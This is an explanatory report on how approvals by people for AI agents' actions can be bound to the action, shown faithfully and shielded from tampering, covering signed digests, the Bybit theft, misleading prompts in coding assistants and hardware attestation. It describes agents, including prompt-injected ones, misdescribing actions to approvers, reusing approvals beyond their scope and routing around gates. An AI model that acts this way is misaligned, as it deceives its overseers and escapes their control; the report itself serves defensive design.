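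These results come from 20 trials per attack and design, part of a larger set of 27,108. More trials would add little because the design determines the outcome. An approval is valid for any action unless it is bound to a specific one. The trials mainly confirm that the software follows the protocol. They used a simulated approver and one scripted technique per attack, so they do not rule out an attack that nobody thought of.

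Whether grants improved security depended on how carefully the simulated approver read requests. In the other bound designs, the attempt to reach a new recipient appeared as an ordinary approval request, and the simulated approver missed the changed recipient 20% of the time. The attempt failed under ASU because its grant excluded new recipients. But with a simulated approver who often approves without reading, the attack succeeded in 70% of trials with grants and 30% without them, because one careless approval of a grant also covers its later uses.

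### Three other designs

Digest-bound approval did not begin with ASU. Kodathala and colleagues say that their construction is deliberately conventional, and they credit several earlier designs.

#### Microsoft's action-bound approval

The Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source project that, according to Microsoft (2026), adds policy enforcement, identity checks and sandboxing to AI agents. Kodathala and colleagues tested its approval protocol, which was accepted in June 2026, and found it to be the strongest of the designs in their study that were not their own.

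The protocol computes a digest of the whole action, accepts each approval only once and stops the action if any check fails. It does not count a language model's output as a human approval. In the tests, it rejected actions that had changed after approval, and an extra field hidden in a request changed the digest.

The toolkit's standard form writes decimal numbers the way Python does, so a checking program in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. This fault can block a genuine approval, but it does not let a false one through.

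In Microsoft's design, the approver does not sign the action, so the log can show that the system recorded an approval, but an outsider has to trust whoever runs the system. The design also lets the surrounding software decide where the person answers. If the answer comes through a window that the agent controls, the agent may have given the approval itself, and the binding would still protect it.

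#### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with purchases in which the buyer's agent, the merchant and the payment companies do not necessarily trust one another. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the order's contents. The buyer then signs two documents, called mandates, on a trusted surface, meaning a screen that no language model may operate. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, which contains a digest of the merchant's signed order. The payment companies verify the payment mandate, which authorises payment for the same order.

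Several parties therefore check the binding independently, whereas ASU relies on one gateway. The merchant's signature also fixes what the buyer gets for the money, which a bank transfer does not record. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the protocol's checks rejected every attempt to alter a signed purchase.

In the autonomous mode, the buyer signs a set of limits and the agent's public key instead of approving each purchase, and the agent later signs the order. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order is within the limits. This resembles ASU's grants and has a similar weakness. A spending limit applies to the total only if the company running the check keeps count of earlier purchases. In a test without such a count, two payments that were each within the budget both passed.

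#### SUDP

In *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a separate program called the custodian stores the encrypted secret that gives an agent its power, such as a bank password or an access key. The agent proposes an operation, and the person uses a passkey to sign a digest of the operation combined with a fresh token. The custodian accepts each token only once and invalidates it even if a later check fails.

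In the same step, the passkey produces a value from which the person's device derives the key that unlocks the secret. ASU's gateway already has the credentials, so it could in principle make a payment without approval if a bug skipped the check. SUDP's custodian cannot use the secret until the key arrives with the approval, so the design protects against removal as well as spoofing. A thief who copies the custodian's storage gets only encrypted data. The protection is weaker for standing approvals, which allow repeated use, because the custodian has to keep the key. It does not help if an attacker controls the custodian's memory while it is using a secret.

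Yu and colleagues have written a proof, which they have not yet checked by computer, and a working implementation, which adds less than a millisecond per request. They name three preconditions for every such design. The signed description must include every detail that affects what the action may do, the display must show that description faithfully, and the action must follow from the approved description with nothing added later.

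| Design | The approval is tied to | Does the person sign it? | Machine-checked analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | Every argument of one request | Yes | Yes, with three assumptions |
| Microsoft's design | The whole action | No | No |
| Agent Payments Protocol | The merchant's order, or limits set in advance | Yes | Yes, by other researchers, who found inconsistencies |
| SUDP | One operation, or a standing approval | Yes | Planned |

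### Approved commands with wider effects

A bank transfer order describes its effect almost completely, since it moves an amount from one account to another. A command on a programmer's computer can leave much more of its effect unstated. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) measured how often Claude Code ran an approved command whose effect went beyond what the approval covered.

In one test, a permission rule allowed one exact command, which saves a set of changes to a project's history. The project also used a common automatic step that adds all changed files to the set before each save. The agent had an ordinary task, and nobody had tried to manipulate it. In 9 of 20 runs (45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 66%), the save included an edit to a notes file that the approval did not cover. In eight of those runs, the agent used the approved command exactly as written. In the ninth,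 it added a harmless request for a status report.

In ten of the other 11 runs, the agent tried to save a narrower set of changes, and Claude Code refused because the command did not match the approved text. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to save anything. These runs therefore do not show that the gate worked well. The rule blocked the more careful command and allowed the one with the wider effect.

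Wang then tested whether stronger binding would help. A prototype called Approval Token uses a secret key to compute a code from seven items: the user, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the permitted scope and an expiry time. Wang ran the recorded requests through the prototype to see which it would have stopped. It blocked one run, the one with the added status request, which lowered the rate from 45% to 40%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 1). The prototype allowed the eight exact commands because all seven items matched.

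The token did stop two other kinds of misuse. Without it, a helper agent used an approval meant for the main agent in 18 of 19 runs, and with it in none. Approvals carried over from an earlier session in all 20 runs without the token and in none with it, although Wang simulated the earlier session. The token made no difference in another test, where an approved command started a program that read a file the approval didn't cover in all 20 runs.

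Wang tested one product in settings built to expose the gap, so the 45% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. The runs were also not fully independent, because they shared some background information. Wang judged whether an effect was too wide using a policy Wang had written in advance, and did not ask developers what they thought they were approving. A developer who had set up the automatic step might regard the extra file as covered.

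But the explanation applies to every design in this section, because a digest of a command fixes only the command's text, not the other programs, settings and automatic steps that the command sets off when it runs. This breaks the third precondition of Yu and colleagues, that nothing may be added after approval. A passkey would also have produced valid signatures for the same eight commands.

One repair is to ask for approval only once the effect is fixed. The agent could save its changes on its own machine, where they can still be undone. The gate would then show the person the finished set of files, tie the approval to a digest of that set, and publish only that set to the shared server. Kodathala and colleagues mention two similar proposals. EffectGuard asks people to approve the resolved effect instead of the tool call, and AID-Guard rechecks the approved request and the state of the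 outside service just before execution. Where nobody can know the effect in advance, a sandbox can at least limit its reach.

### What a signature proves about intention

Suppose the firm and its bookkeeper disagree about a payment of 2,000 dollars. With ASU, the firm can show that the bookkeeper's passkey signed the digest of a 2,000-dollar payment, and a court's expert could verify this without trusting the firm. This is stronger evidence than an unsigned "yes" in the firm's own database. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, argues that existing standards don't provide this kind of evidence. Those standards can be used to attest that a machine or program is trustworthy, but not that a named person authorised an action.

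The signature still does not prove that the bookkeeper meant to pay 2,000 dollars. A colleague who knows the PIN may have unlocked the phone. The page may have shown 200 dollars. The bookkeeper may have pressed "approve" without reading, or may have read the figure and believed a false explanation for it. The signature is valid in all four cases. ASU therefore claims only that the key signed the digest. It treats the stronger claim, that the person agreed to the effect, as true only under its three assumptions.

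The Agent Payments Protocol specification is less careful about this distinction. It says that verified mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but a signature can be evidence of what the user saw only if the trusted surface showed the right order. The specification also lets one company play all five of its roles, so a merchant could run the screen on which the buyer approves the sale. In an analysis of the protocol cited by Kodathala and colleagues, Aviv and colleagues argue that valid signatures do not guarantee that a transaction reflects what the user wanted.

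In SUDP, Yu and colleagues allow the authoriser, the party that signs, to be an agent with authority from elsewhere instead of a human. This may suit a chain of automated systems, but the verifier must then check who controls each registered key before treating a signature as human approval.

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it. They find that few documented deployments reliably allow all three. A signed digest helps with the first two. To contest the payment, the bookkeeper would need evidence of what the phone displayed, so the firm should keep the stored request and the exact version of the page's code with the signature. But those records would show only what the page should have displayed, unless the firm can also prove that the phone ran that code.

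## Showing the approver the real action

Even a signature securely bound to one payment is of little use if the screen showed the bookkeeper a different one. The firm may even be worse off than with no signature, because it then holds strong evidence that the bookkeeper approved a payment they never saw.

### What you see is what you sign

Researchers who study digital signatures use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the content on the screen match the content that the key signs. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) recounts how signed electronic documents have repeatedly failed this requirement. A person signing on paper signs the same sheet they read, but on a computer one program displays the text and another may sign it, and nothing forces the two to use the same data.

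One part of the remedy is a trusted display. Code that the attacker cannot influence generates its content from the real action. The other part is a trusted path, a channel between the person and that code. No other program can draw on or cover what the person sees there, or answer for the person. In his 1972 reference monitor design, Anderson simply assumed a secure channel between the user and the machine.

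Any program can draw a convincing copy of a login screen and collect the password. Windows, for example, guards against this with a "secure attention key", the combination Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which it reserves for itself. A user who presses it first knows that the login screen that follows comes from the operating system, but one who forgets may still type into an imitation. The combination also confirms only that the operating system drew the screen, and a genuine program can still display false information that it received from elsewhere.

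A hardware wallet, a small device that stores the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, goes further because it has its own screen and buttons. The computer sends it a transaction, the device displays the details, and the owner approves by pressing one of its buttons. Someone who controls the computer can't change what the device shows. A passkey on a phone doesn't give this assurance, because it signs the challenge without displaying it.

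### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Several authorised people who had hardware wallets had approved the transfer.

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, each transfer needed signatures from several employees, who used a third-party platform, Safe{Wallet}. Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, this arrangement kept any employee from acting alone.

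The weakness was in the platform's interface. The Safe{Wallet} team found that the attackers had compromised a developer's machine, which led to the proposal of a disguised transaction (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). Bybit (2025) also said that the attackers used a Safe developer's credentials to get into Safe's infrastructure and "totally deceive signers into approving a malicious transaction".

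Bybit and Safe{Wallet} each had an interest in clearing their own systems. Bybit said outside investigators had found no compromise of its infrastructure. The Safe{Wallet} team said a review had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts, the programs on the blockchain that control the money. Safe then hired the security firm Mandiant. Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reports that the new investigation again found the contract intact and the interface altered, so the accounts agree on what failed.

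This was a very pure case of spoofing. The system requested approval, the right people gave it, and their signatures were genuine. Binding also held, because the transaction that ran was the one they had signed.

An expert interviewed by Communications of the ACM said that the web interface displayed a legitimate transaction, and that the signers approved it without verifying the full details on the hardware device. Ledger's *Beyond the Quorum* (2025) describes the transaction they were asked to sign as complex and not readable by a person. Ledger sells hardware wallets meant to prevent such thefts, so it has a reason to blame the display rather than the signers. Still, most trained staff could not have checked such data, which made the hardware device a poor last defence against a false display.

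Having several signers did not help either, because they all relied on the same interface, which made the false display a common-cause failure. A fourth or fifth signer using the same web page would have seen the same false transaction. An extra signature adds protection against a false display only if that signer can inspect the transaction another way.

Five months earlier, Radiant Capital had lost roughly $50 million in a case that the security company Cyfrin describes as structurally identical. There too, people with hardware wallets approved what their interface showed as a routine operation.

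### What wallet makers changed

The Safe{Wallet} team rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and promised to lead an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify. The first two measures dealt with this intrusion but would not protect the users of another platform whose interface an attacker altered.

The wider effort targets "blind signing", which means approving a transaction one cannot read. Ledger (2026) had launched an alternative called Clear Signing in 2023, before the theft. In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, took over as its neutral host, and a working group of wallet developers and security firms released an open standard. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, explains for the foundation how it works:

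1. Somebody, usually the developer of an application, writes a structured description of what its transactions do.
2. A public registry stores the description.
3. Independent reviewers check the description and attest that it is accurate.
4. The wallet decides which sources to trust and uses the description to show the transaction in readable form.

The description is separate from the transaction, so wallets can also display transactions from existing applications, but users have to trust another party. If a wallet accepts a wrong description, its owner will read false information and produce a valid signature, much as the Bybit signers did. The reviews make this less likely if the wallet requires them.

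Adoption is still partial. In May 2026 Bankless counted more than 40 protocols with published descriptions, including Safe. Ledger requires readable transactions in one category of apps, those that offer staking and similar services. A single unreadable call is enough for Ledger to reject such an app, according to its *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts*. Ledger acknowledges that outside its own wallet app, a readable display depends on each application's developer.

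The research firm Four Pillars points out that the standard can block an attack like the one on Bybit only if the person verifies the transaction on the hardware wallet's own screen. A readable description on the altered web page would have been just as false as what the signers saw there. The approver therefore needs both a plain description and a trusted path to display it, and Bybit's signers effectively had only the trusted path.

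An approver may see an accurate description of a transaction and still not know its result, which can depend on what else has happened on the blockchain by the time it runs. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation said it was exploring assertions, which are conditions that a transaction's final outcome must meet. A technical proposal by lightclient (2025), an Ethereum developer, would let a contract inspect the changes in balances and other results, and undo the transaction if they fail the check. For example, a user could require that no more than 200 dollars leave the account. Checking outcomes would also help with approved commands that have wider effects than their text suggests, the problem Wang measured in Claude Code. The condition would have to come from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, because an altered interface could otherwise supply a harmless-looking condition along with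 the harmful transaction.

### Consent integrity for AI agents

Weng carries these ideas over to coding agents under the name "consent integrity". A system has this property if four conditions hold for every consequential action:

- **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program outside the agent, which Weng calls a mediator, computes what the person sees from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
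- **Faithfulness.** The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it destroys anything for good.
- **Trusted path.** The agent cannot draw on or cover the display, and cannot answer in the person's place.
- **Binding.** No other action can run under the approval.

Digests and signatures satisfy only the last condition. The first two are harder to meet for an agent than for a hardware wallet, for two reasons.

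A hardware wallet can inspect a transaction independently of the computer, which may be compromised. Many AI agents, however, write the description of their own actions, and an agent that has followed a stranger's hidden instructions can describe the stranger's action as the user's task. The mediator therefore has to observe the real action as it leaves the agent and treat the agent's explanation as untrusted text.

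The mediator often observes a low-level event there, such as a program starting, a network request or a write to a file. Somebody may also have disguised the event. The mediator has to translate it into something a person can judge, without the agent's help. A line of shell code may mean little even to a programmer. A payment tool largely avoids this difficulty, because the bookkeeper already understands a payee, an account and an amount.

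Weng accepts that no program can explain every action, and gives compiled software as an example. The achievable version of the property is therefore weaker: if the mediator cannot classify an action, it must label the action as uninspectable or high-risk, and never present it as safe. The goal is to have no "silent approval bypass", meaning that no dangerous action runs unless the mediator has shown the danger or flagged the action.

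#### A prototype and its trust list

Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, analyses commands, writes the display and binds the approval to the command. It keeps a trust list of tools whose commands may run without a prompt if the analysis finds nothing dangerous. Weng tested it on two public collections compiled by other people: GTFOBins, which catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr, which contains examples of normal use. The proportions below are calculated from Weng's counts and rates.

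| What the prototype did | 1,330 catalogued misuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Did not ask | 10.0% | 4.1% |

All 133 misuses that passed silently used a tool on the trust list. Eight were harmless operations such as creating a folder, and 85 wrote only to temporary folders. Another 19 wrote files that could do harm only if a later step used them. Weng counts the remaining 21 as genuine failures of the analysis.

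Shortening the trust list would catch more misuses but also cause more prompts for ordinary work. Most of the ordinary commands marked uninspectable, 83.4% of the whole collection, got that label only because their tool was missing from the list. Weng concludes that a mediator that inspects only the agent's outgoing actions can adjust this trade-off but cannot avoid it. Better analysis helps somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more attempts to read passwords or write outside the project, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%.

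The label "uninspectable" is also of little use to the approver, because the prototype attached it to ordinary commands more often than to misuses. A programmer who sees it on nearly every command learns nothing from it. A named danger is better evidence of misuse, since it was more than three times as common among misuses as among ordinary commands.

The prototype let through a larger share of the misuses than of the ordinary commands, probably because the two collections cover different programs. The misuses involve 478 fairly standard programs, while the ordinary examples come from 6,503 tools, many of them obscure and so absent from the trust list. A programmer who mostly uses a few common tools would probably see prompts at a lower rate than 87.0%.

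The prototype also explained or flagged all 22 misleading requests that Weng wrote for it. Weng warns against relying on this result, because an earlier version had also scored perfectly on its author's own cases while missing common misuses. The prototype also assumes, without ensuring, that the agent cannot bypass the mediator and that a trusted path to the person exists, which are two of the hardest parts of the problem.

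These figures support giving an agent narrow tools for its most consequential actions. A payment tool with a fixed list of fields can have a complete and readable card, which no mediator can guarantee for an arbitrary command.

### Designing a card that cannot mislead

Kodathala and colleagues designed the approval card in their gateway, ASU, around fixed fields of this kind. The card lists every recipient in its title and marks each value with its type. It makes invisible characters visible, shortens very long values and warns that it has done so, and keeps names the agent chose apart from the card's own labels. The agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

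Kodathala and colleagues found that some other systems tie an approval to a specific action more carefully than they show that action to the approver. In the Agent Payments Protocol, the signature covers the merchant's identifier, but the sample card shows a name the merchant chose, so two merchants could look the same. The toolkit for the Model Context Protocol includes a form that a tool's server can use to send the user a question, and the toolkit passes on the server's text unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical questions. The protocol's specification already includes an instruction to use another method for sensitive requests. OpenClaw's card did better because it reveals invisible characters and limits the length of what it shows.

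#### False descriptions and simulated approvers

To measure how much a trusted card helps, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs a user's task with an action an attacker wants. They replayed 609 pairs through the gateway. In the main test, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's task. A program acted as the approver, comparing the card with what the task required and refusing the action if they differed.

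When the agent wrote the card, the attacker's action succeeded in 54% of cases (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%). With the trusted card, it succeeded in 3% (0% to 11%). The remaining successes were all actions the policy allowed without human approval, so no card could have prevented them.

The simulated approver was more careful than any person, and its success depended on using the card. The researchers tried a second simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The trusted card made no difference for this approver, and the attacker's action again succeeded in 54% of cases. Removing the explanation lowered the figure to 5%. An "untrusted" label protects only people who act on it, so a designer who expects hurried approvers has good reason to leave out the agent's text.

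An accurate but incomplete card also let more attacks through. In a test with honest descriptions and an approver that sometimes overlooked details, 20% of the attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and the amount, the two items that European rules require for payments. With the full card, 6% got through. The smaller card left out the text and extra recipients of the attacker's emails.

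In these experiments, the phone added no measurable protection. Showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same results in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 comparisons in the researchers' other tests. The three exceptions came from ASU's standing grants. But the researchers never let the attacker alter what the computer displayed, as the attackers did at Bybit. The experiments therefore support careful rendering, but they don't test whether a second screen helps against that kind of attack.

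#### Language models as approvers

In another experiment, 15 language models from nine vendors judged 34 requests, of which 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless but looked slightly unusual. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the trusted card alone, and the trusted card with the agent's explanation. The models judged each form of each request four times and gave reasons, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

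The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card. Every model improved, with individual refusal rates ranging from 13% to 52% with the description alone and from 90% to 100% with the card. In one example, the user had asked the agent to email a report to a manager, but the agent's request included another recipient that its description left out. All 15 models approved the request based on the description and refused it based on the card. A more capable model would not have done better with the description, because it contained nothing suspicious.

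The card was least effective against attacks that changed a visible detail to another plausible value, which the models refused 88% of the time. Unlike the simulated approver that believed everything, the models were hardly affected by the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw only the description. Most of these false refusals came from the test's design. To avoid using real documents, the researchers had filled messages and files with placeholder text such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card but not in the description. A model that saw the card could therefore reasonably object that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals. Without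 those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

The placeholders cannot explain the improvement in catching attacks. The trusted card would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refused attack where a model mentioned the placeholder were counted as a miss. But the false refusals point to a real drawback, because a card that shows more gives the approver more to object to.

None of these experiments involved human subjects. The simulated approvers' error rates were assumptions, and the results from language models are evidence only about language models. The experiments show that a trusted card contains the information an approver needs and that an agent's description often omits it. They don't measure how many people would use that information.

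### Is a misleading prompt a vulnerability?

In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that approval prompts in six AI coding assistants could mislead users about which file they were allowing the agent to change. The vendors disagreed about whether this was a security flaw.

Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that all three rated it high or critical and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it. Amazon had already published a security bulletin in June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), which gave the problem an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *CVE-2026-12958* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the entry with a severity of 8.5 out of 10 and tells users which version to install. Two other vendors,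 Augment and Windsurf, acknowledged Wiz's report, then stopped responding.

Anthropic rejected the report. According to Wiz, it called the problem "outside our threat model", meaning that the product isn't designed to resist this kind of attack. Anthropic documents a folder-trust dialog, and its argument is presumably that a user who trusts a folder full of hostile files has already made the decisive mistake. The argument has some merit, because running a hostile project's code is dangerous whatever the prompts show.

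But trusting a folder is a broad decision made before the agent has proposed anything, whereas a prompt covers one action. If trusting the folder were enough, the prompt would be unnecessary. Amazon's bulletin takes the stricter view, and also treats as a vulnerability a second flaw that can do harm only after the user has agreed to trust the workspace. A prompt that misstates the action also fails the first condition of Weng's definition, whatever the user agreed to earlier.

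The dispute continued in November. 송 reported in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (2026) that a security researcher claimed the approval window in Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor could still show a misleading file location. The researcher said Anthropic had closed the report as informational and had strengthened only the command-line version.

Weng notes that vendors had given much the same answer to an earlier report of misleading prompts, and takes this as a sign that the field has no settled standard for what an approval prompt must guarantee. When a vendor classifies a false prompt as a vulnerability, administrators get a public notice, a severity rating and the number of the version that fixes it. Otherwise, a company may keep relying on the prompt without learning that it can be wrong, or that only some versions of the product have a fix.

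## Proving that the gate is still in place

The bookkeeper's signature on a payment is evidence about that payment only. Suppose an insider replaces the gateway's program with a version that lets some payments through without asking for approval. Every approval the bookkeeper did give still verifies, and the other payments leave no signature for an auditor to examine, so the firm's approval records could look perfect for months.

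The gateway's own log is not enough to prove that the gate is still in place. A signature on the log shows which key signed it, but not which program was using the key. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to a flight crew's logbook, which may be honest and carefully kept but comes from the party under suspicion. An investigator would rather have the flight recorder, which somebody other than the airline built and sealed. The nearest equivalent for a computer is remote attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running.

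### How a machine proves what it is running

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a set of registers. A program can change a register only by adding a measurement, the digest of a program or settings file, which the chip combines with the value already there, so the program cannot set the register to a value of its choice.

Measuring begins when the machine starts. A small program in read-only memory measures the boot loader and only then runs it. The boot loader does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the gateway. Each component is therefore recorded before it can interfere. Settings matter too, because they can change what a program does. The boot loader of systemd, a software suite that many Linux systems use, measures its own configuration file, as well as the operating system's start-up options before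 they take effect.

The chip updates the register by a fixed rule. As the firmware company 3mdeb (2020) describes it, the rule joins the old value to the new measurement and computes the digest of the result:

> new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

Here H is a digest function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If *m*₁ is the measurement of the boot loader, *m*₂ that of the operating system and *m*₃ that of the gateway with its policy, the register goes through three steps from its starting value *v*₀:

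> *v*₁ = H(*v*₀ ‖ *m*₁)
>
> *v*₂ = H(*v*₁ ‖ *m*₂)
>
> *v*₃ = H(*v*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

The final value depends on every component and their order. If somebody has altered the gateway, the last step gives a different value, *v*₃′. The altered gateway can add more measurements once it is running, but to restore the expected value it would have to find an *x* for which H(*v*₃′ ‖ *x*) = *v*₃, which is beyond practical computation. *Platform Configuration Registers*, by Arthur and Challener, gives this one-way step as the reason nobody can remove a measurement. A restart clears the register but also restarts the measuring.

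To check the machine, a verifier sends it a fresh nonce. The chip signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key it protects. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the register values with the ones it expects. Without the nonce, an altered machine could send a signed statement saved before the alteration.

Sokolov tried this sequence on a simulated TPM. The verifier accepted a good machine, flagged one with a different model measurement, and rejected an old statement replayed under a new nonce. The signed statement also covered the digest of an action's recorded outcome, and the check failed for a substituted outcome. Sokolov ran each case only once, with a made-up action record and no real security chip, so the trial shows only that the parts work together.

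### Who vouches for what

The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard, and it leaves the message formats to others. Its roles fit the bookkeeper's firm as follows:

| Role | Task | In the payment example |
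|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The gateway machine |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A service that checks measurements |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The service that holds the bank credential |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The team that builds the gateway |
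| Verifier owner and relying party owner | Set the rules for accepting evidence and results | The firm's administrators |

One organisation can play several roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design with an "attestation plane" that checks an agent's model, tools and standing instructions against approved versions before each run. According to the paper, these checks run inside the monitor's own process, in a simulation, and do not measure the monitor's program file or the machine. They can catch a swapped tool but not a swapped monitor, which is the failure that matters for an approval gate. A buyer who sees the word "attestation" in a product description should therefore ask what does the measuring and whether the operator can change it.

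### Releasing the credential only to the approved gate

An attestation is a control only when something valuable depends on it. For a payment gateway, the obvious choice is to make access to the bank credential depend on it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the necessary parts. The gateway runs in an enclave, an isolated environment on a cloud server, and the firm stores the bank credential only in encrypted form. AWS describes how its key service then controls the decryption:

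1. The firm writes a key policy that lists the measurements of the approved gateway.
2. The gateway asks the key service to decrypt, and attaches a signed document with its current measurements.
3. The key service compares the two sets of measurements and refuses if they differ or if the document is missing.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts its answer so that only that enclave can read it.

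Suppose an insider alters the gateway so that some payments skip approval. The altered gateway has a different measurement, so it cannot obtain the credential, and all payments stop. Suppliers complain and someone investigates, whereas the removal of a permission prompt can go unnoticed. To avoid the outage, the insider must also change the key policy, which takes a separate permission that the firm can give to somebody else. AWS also includes the measurements in its audit log of requests to the key service, so an investigator can see which version of the gateway requested the key.

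For this to work, the measurement has to cover the approval policy as well as the program. Otherwise an insider could exempt all payments under 10,000 dollars from approval without changing any measured file. The list of approvers' passkeys changes too often to be part of a fixed program, so it needs its own protection. Genuine updates also change the measurement. If the firm keeps old versions on its list of accepted measurements to make updates easier, an insider can bring back one with a known bug.

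The key policy can also contain a more direct gap. If a customer does not write a key policy, AWS creates a default that gives the account owning the key full access, including decryption, and lets the account's administrators pass that access on. If a firm adds a condition for the gateway but keeps this broad permission, administrators can still grant access that bypasses the condition. AWS recommends granting only the access that each user needs.

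Birkholz and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for industrial plants, where equipment that handles hazardous chemicals would accept commands only from machines whose software passes the check. The key switch on a safety controller does not provide this check.

#### What it costs

The closest published test on AI agents concerns an automated guardrail, a program that checks the agent's output, rather than a human approval step. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put OpenClaw agents and a guardrail together in an AWS enclave, which let users verify that the advertised guardrail had run. Verification caught every change the researchers made to a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the signed document (100 trials) and the agent's response (100 trials).

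Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave, and each signed document added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one at about one cent. Over a year of continuous use, that is roughly 1,700 dollars instead of 90. A hobbyist would notice the difference, but a firm that moves large sums through the gateway could easily justify it.

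### What attestation leaves open

A matching measurement shows that the approved code started, but not that the code is correct. The content-safety guardrail that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and each of its mistakes would still come with a valid attestation. The researchers warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety. The Therac-25's faulty counter would also have passed, because the fault was in the approved software.

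The signed evidence also doesn't show that the machine is still uncompromised. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may date from the last restart, weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine's state can always change just after it produces the evidence. If an intruder exploits a bug in the running gateway, the measurement of the program file doesn't change. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if the gateway has to restart and be verified again to get a new one, but restarting doesn't fix the bug.

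*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes a system called AEGIS that attests to whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. This might reveal a compromise that a start-up measurement misses, but somebody has to define acceptable behaviour in advance, which is harder than listing digests.

The most serious problem that measuring the gateway can miss is a second route around it. The gateway can be genuine, correct and uncompromised while the agent pays a bill through a browser with an open banking session. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about attested agents, which can still silently acquire new tools. No measurement of one machine can rule out a copy of the password on another, so the firm has to check at the bank. It can have the bank cancel all older credentials, then check each bank statement for payments with no matching approval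 record, since those payments bypassed the gate.

#### Trust in the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported weaknesses in processors and security chips that could undermine confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a running program from the machine's operator. Many of these weaknesses can be exploited only with physical access to the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places a physical attack outside the product's threat model, but announces mitigations anyway. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* recommends firmware updates for flaws in the TPM reference code that could let a local attacker with elevated privileges falsify attestation keys.

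Attestation is therefore much more reliable against a remote intruder or a dishonest programmer than against whoever houses the server. In the AWS arrangement, AWS supplies the hardware, checks the evidence and holds the key, so the firm gains protection from its own staff but still has to trust AWS.

Apple went further in spreading this trust when it extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on servers, to Google's data centres in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the system does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop privileged attackers. For components that could leak user data, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's chip should not be enough to forge an attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the approved hardware. Few firms could afford to copy all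 of this for a payment gateway.

### Logs that reveal changes

The chaining rule also protects records. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. If somebody changes the amount in entry 41, that entry's digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. Updating entry 42 to match breaks the link to entry 43, and so on to the end of the log.

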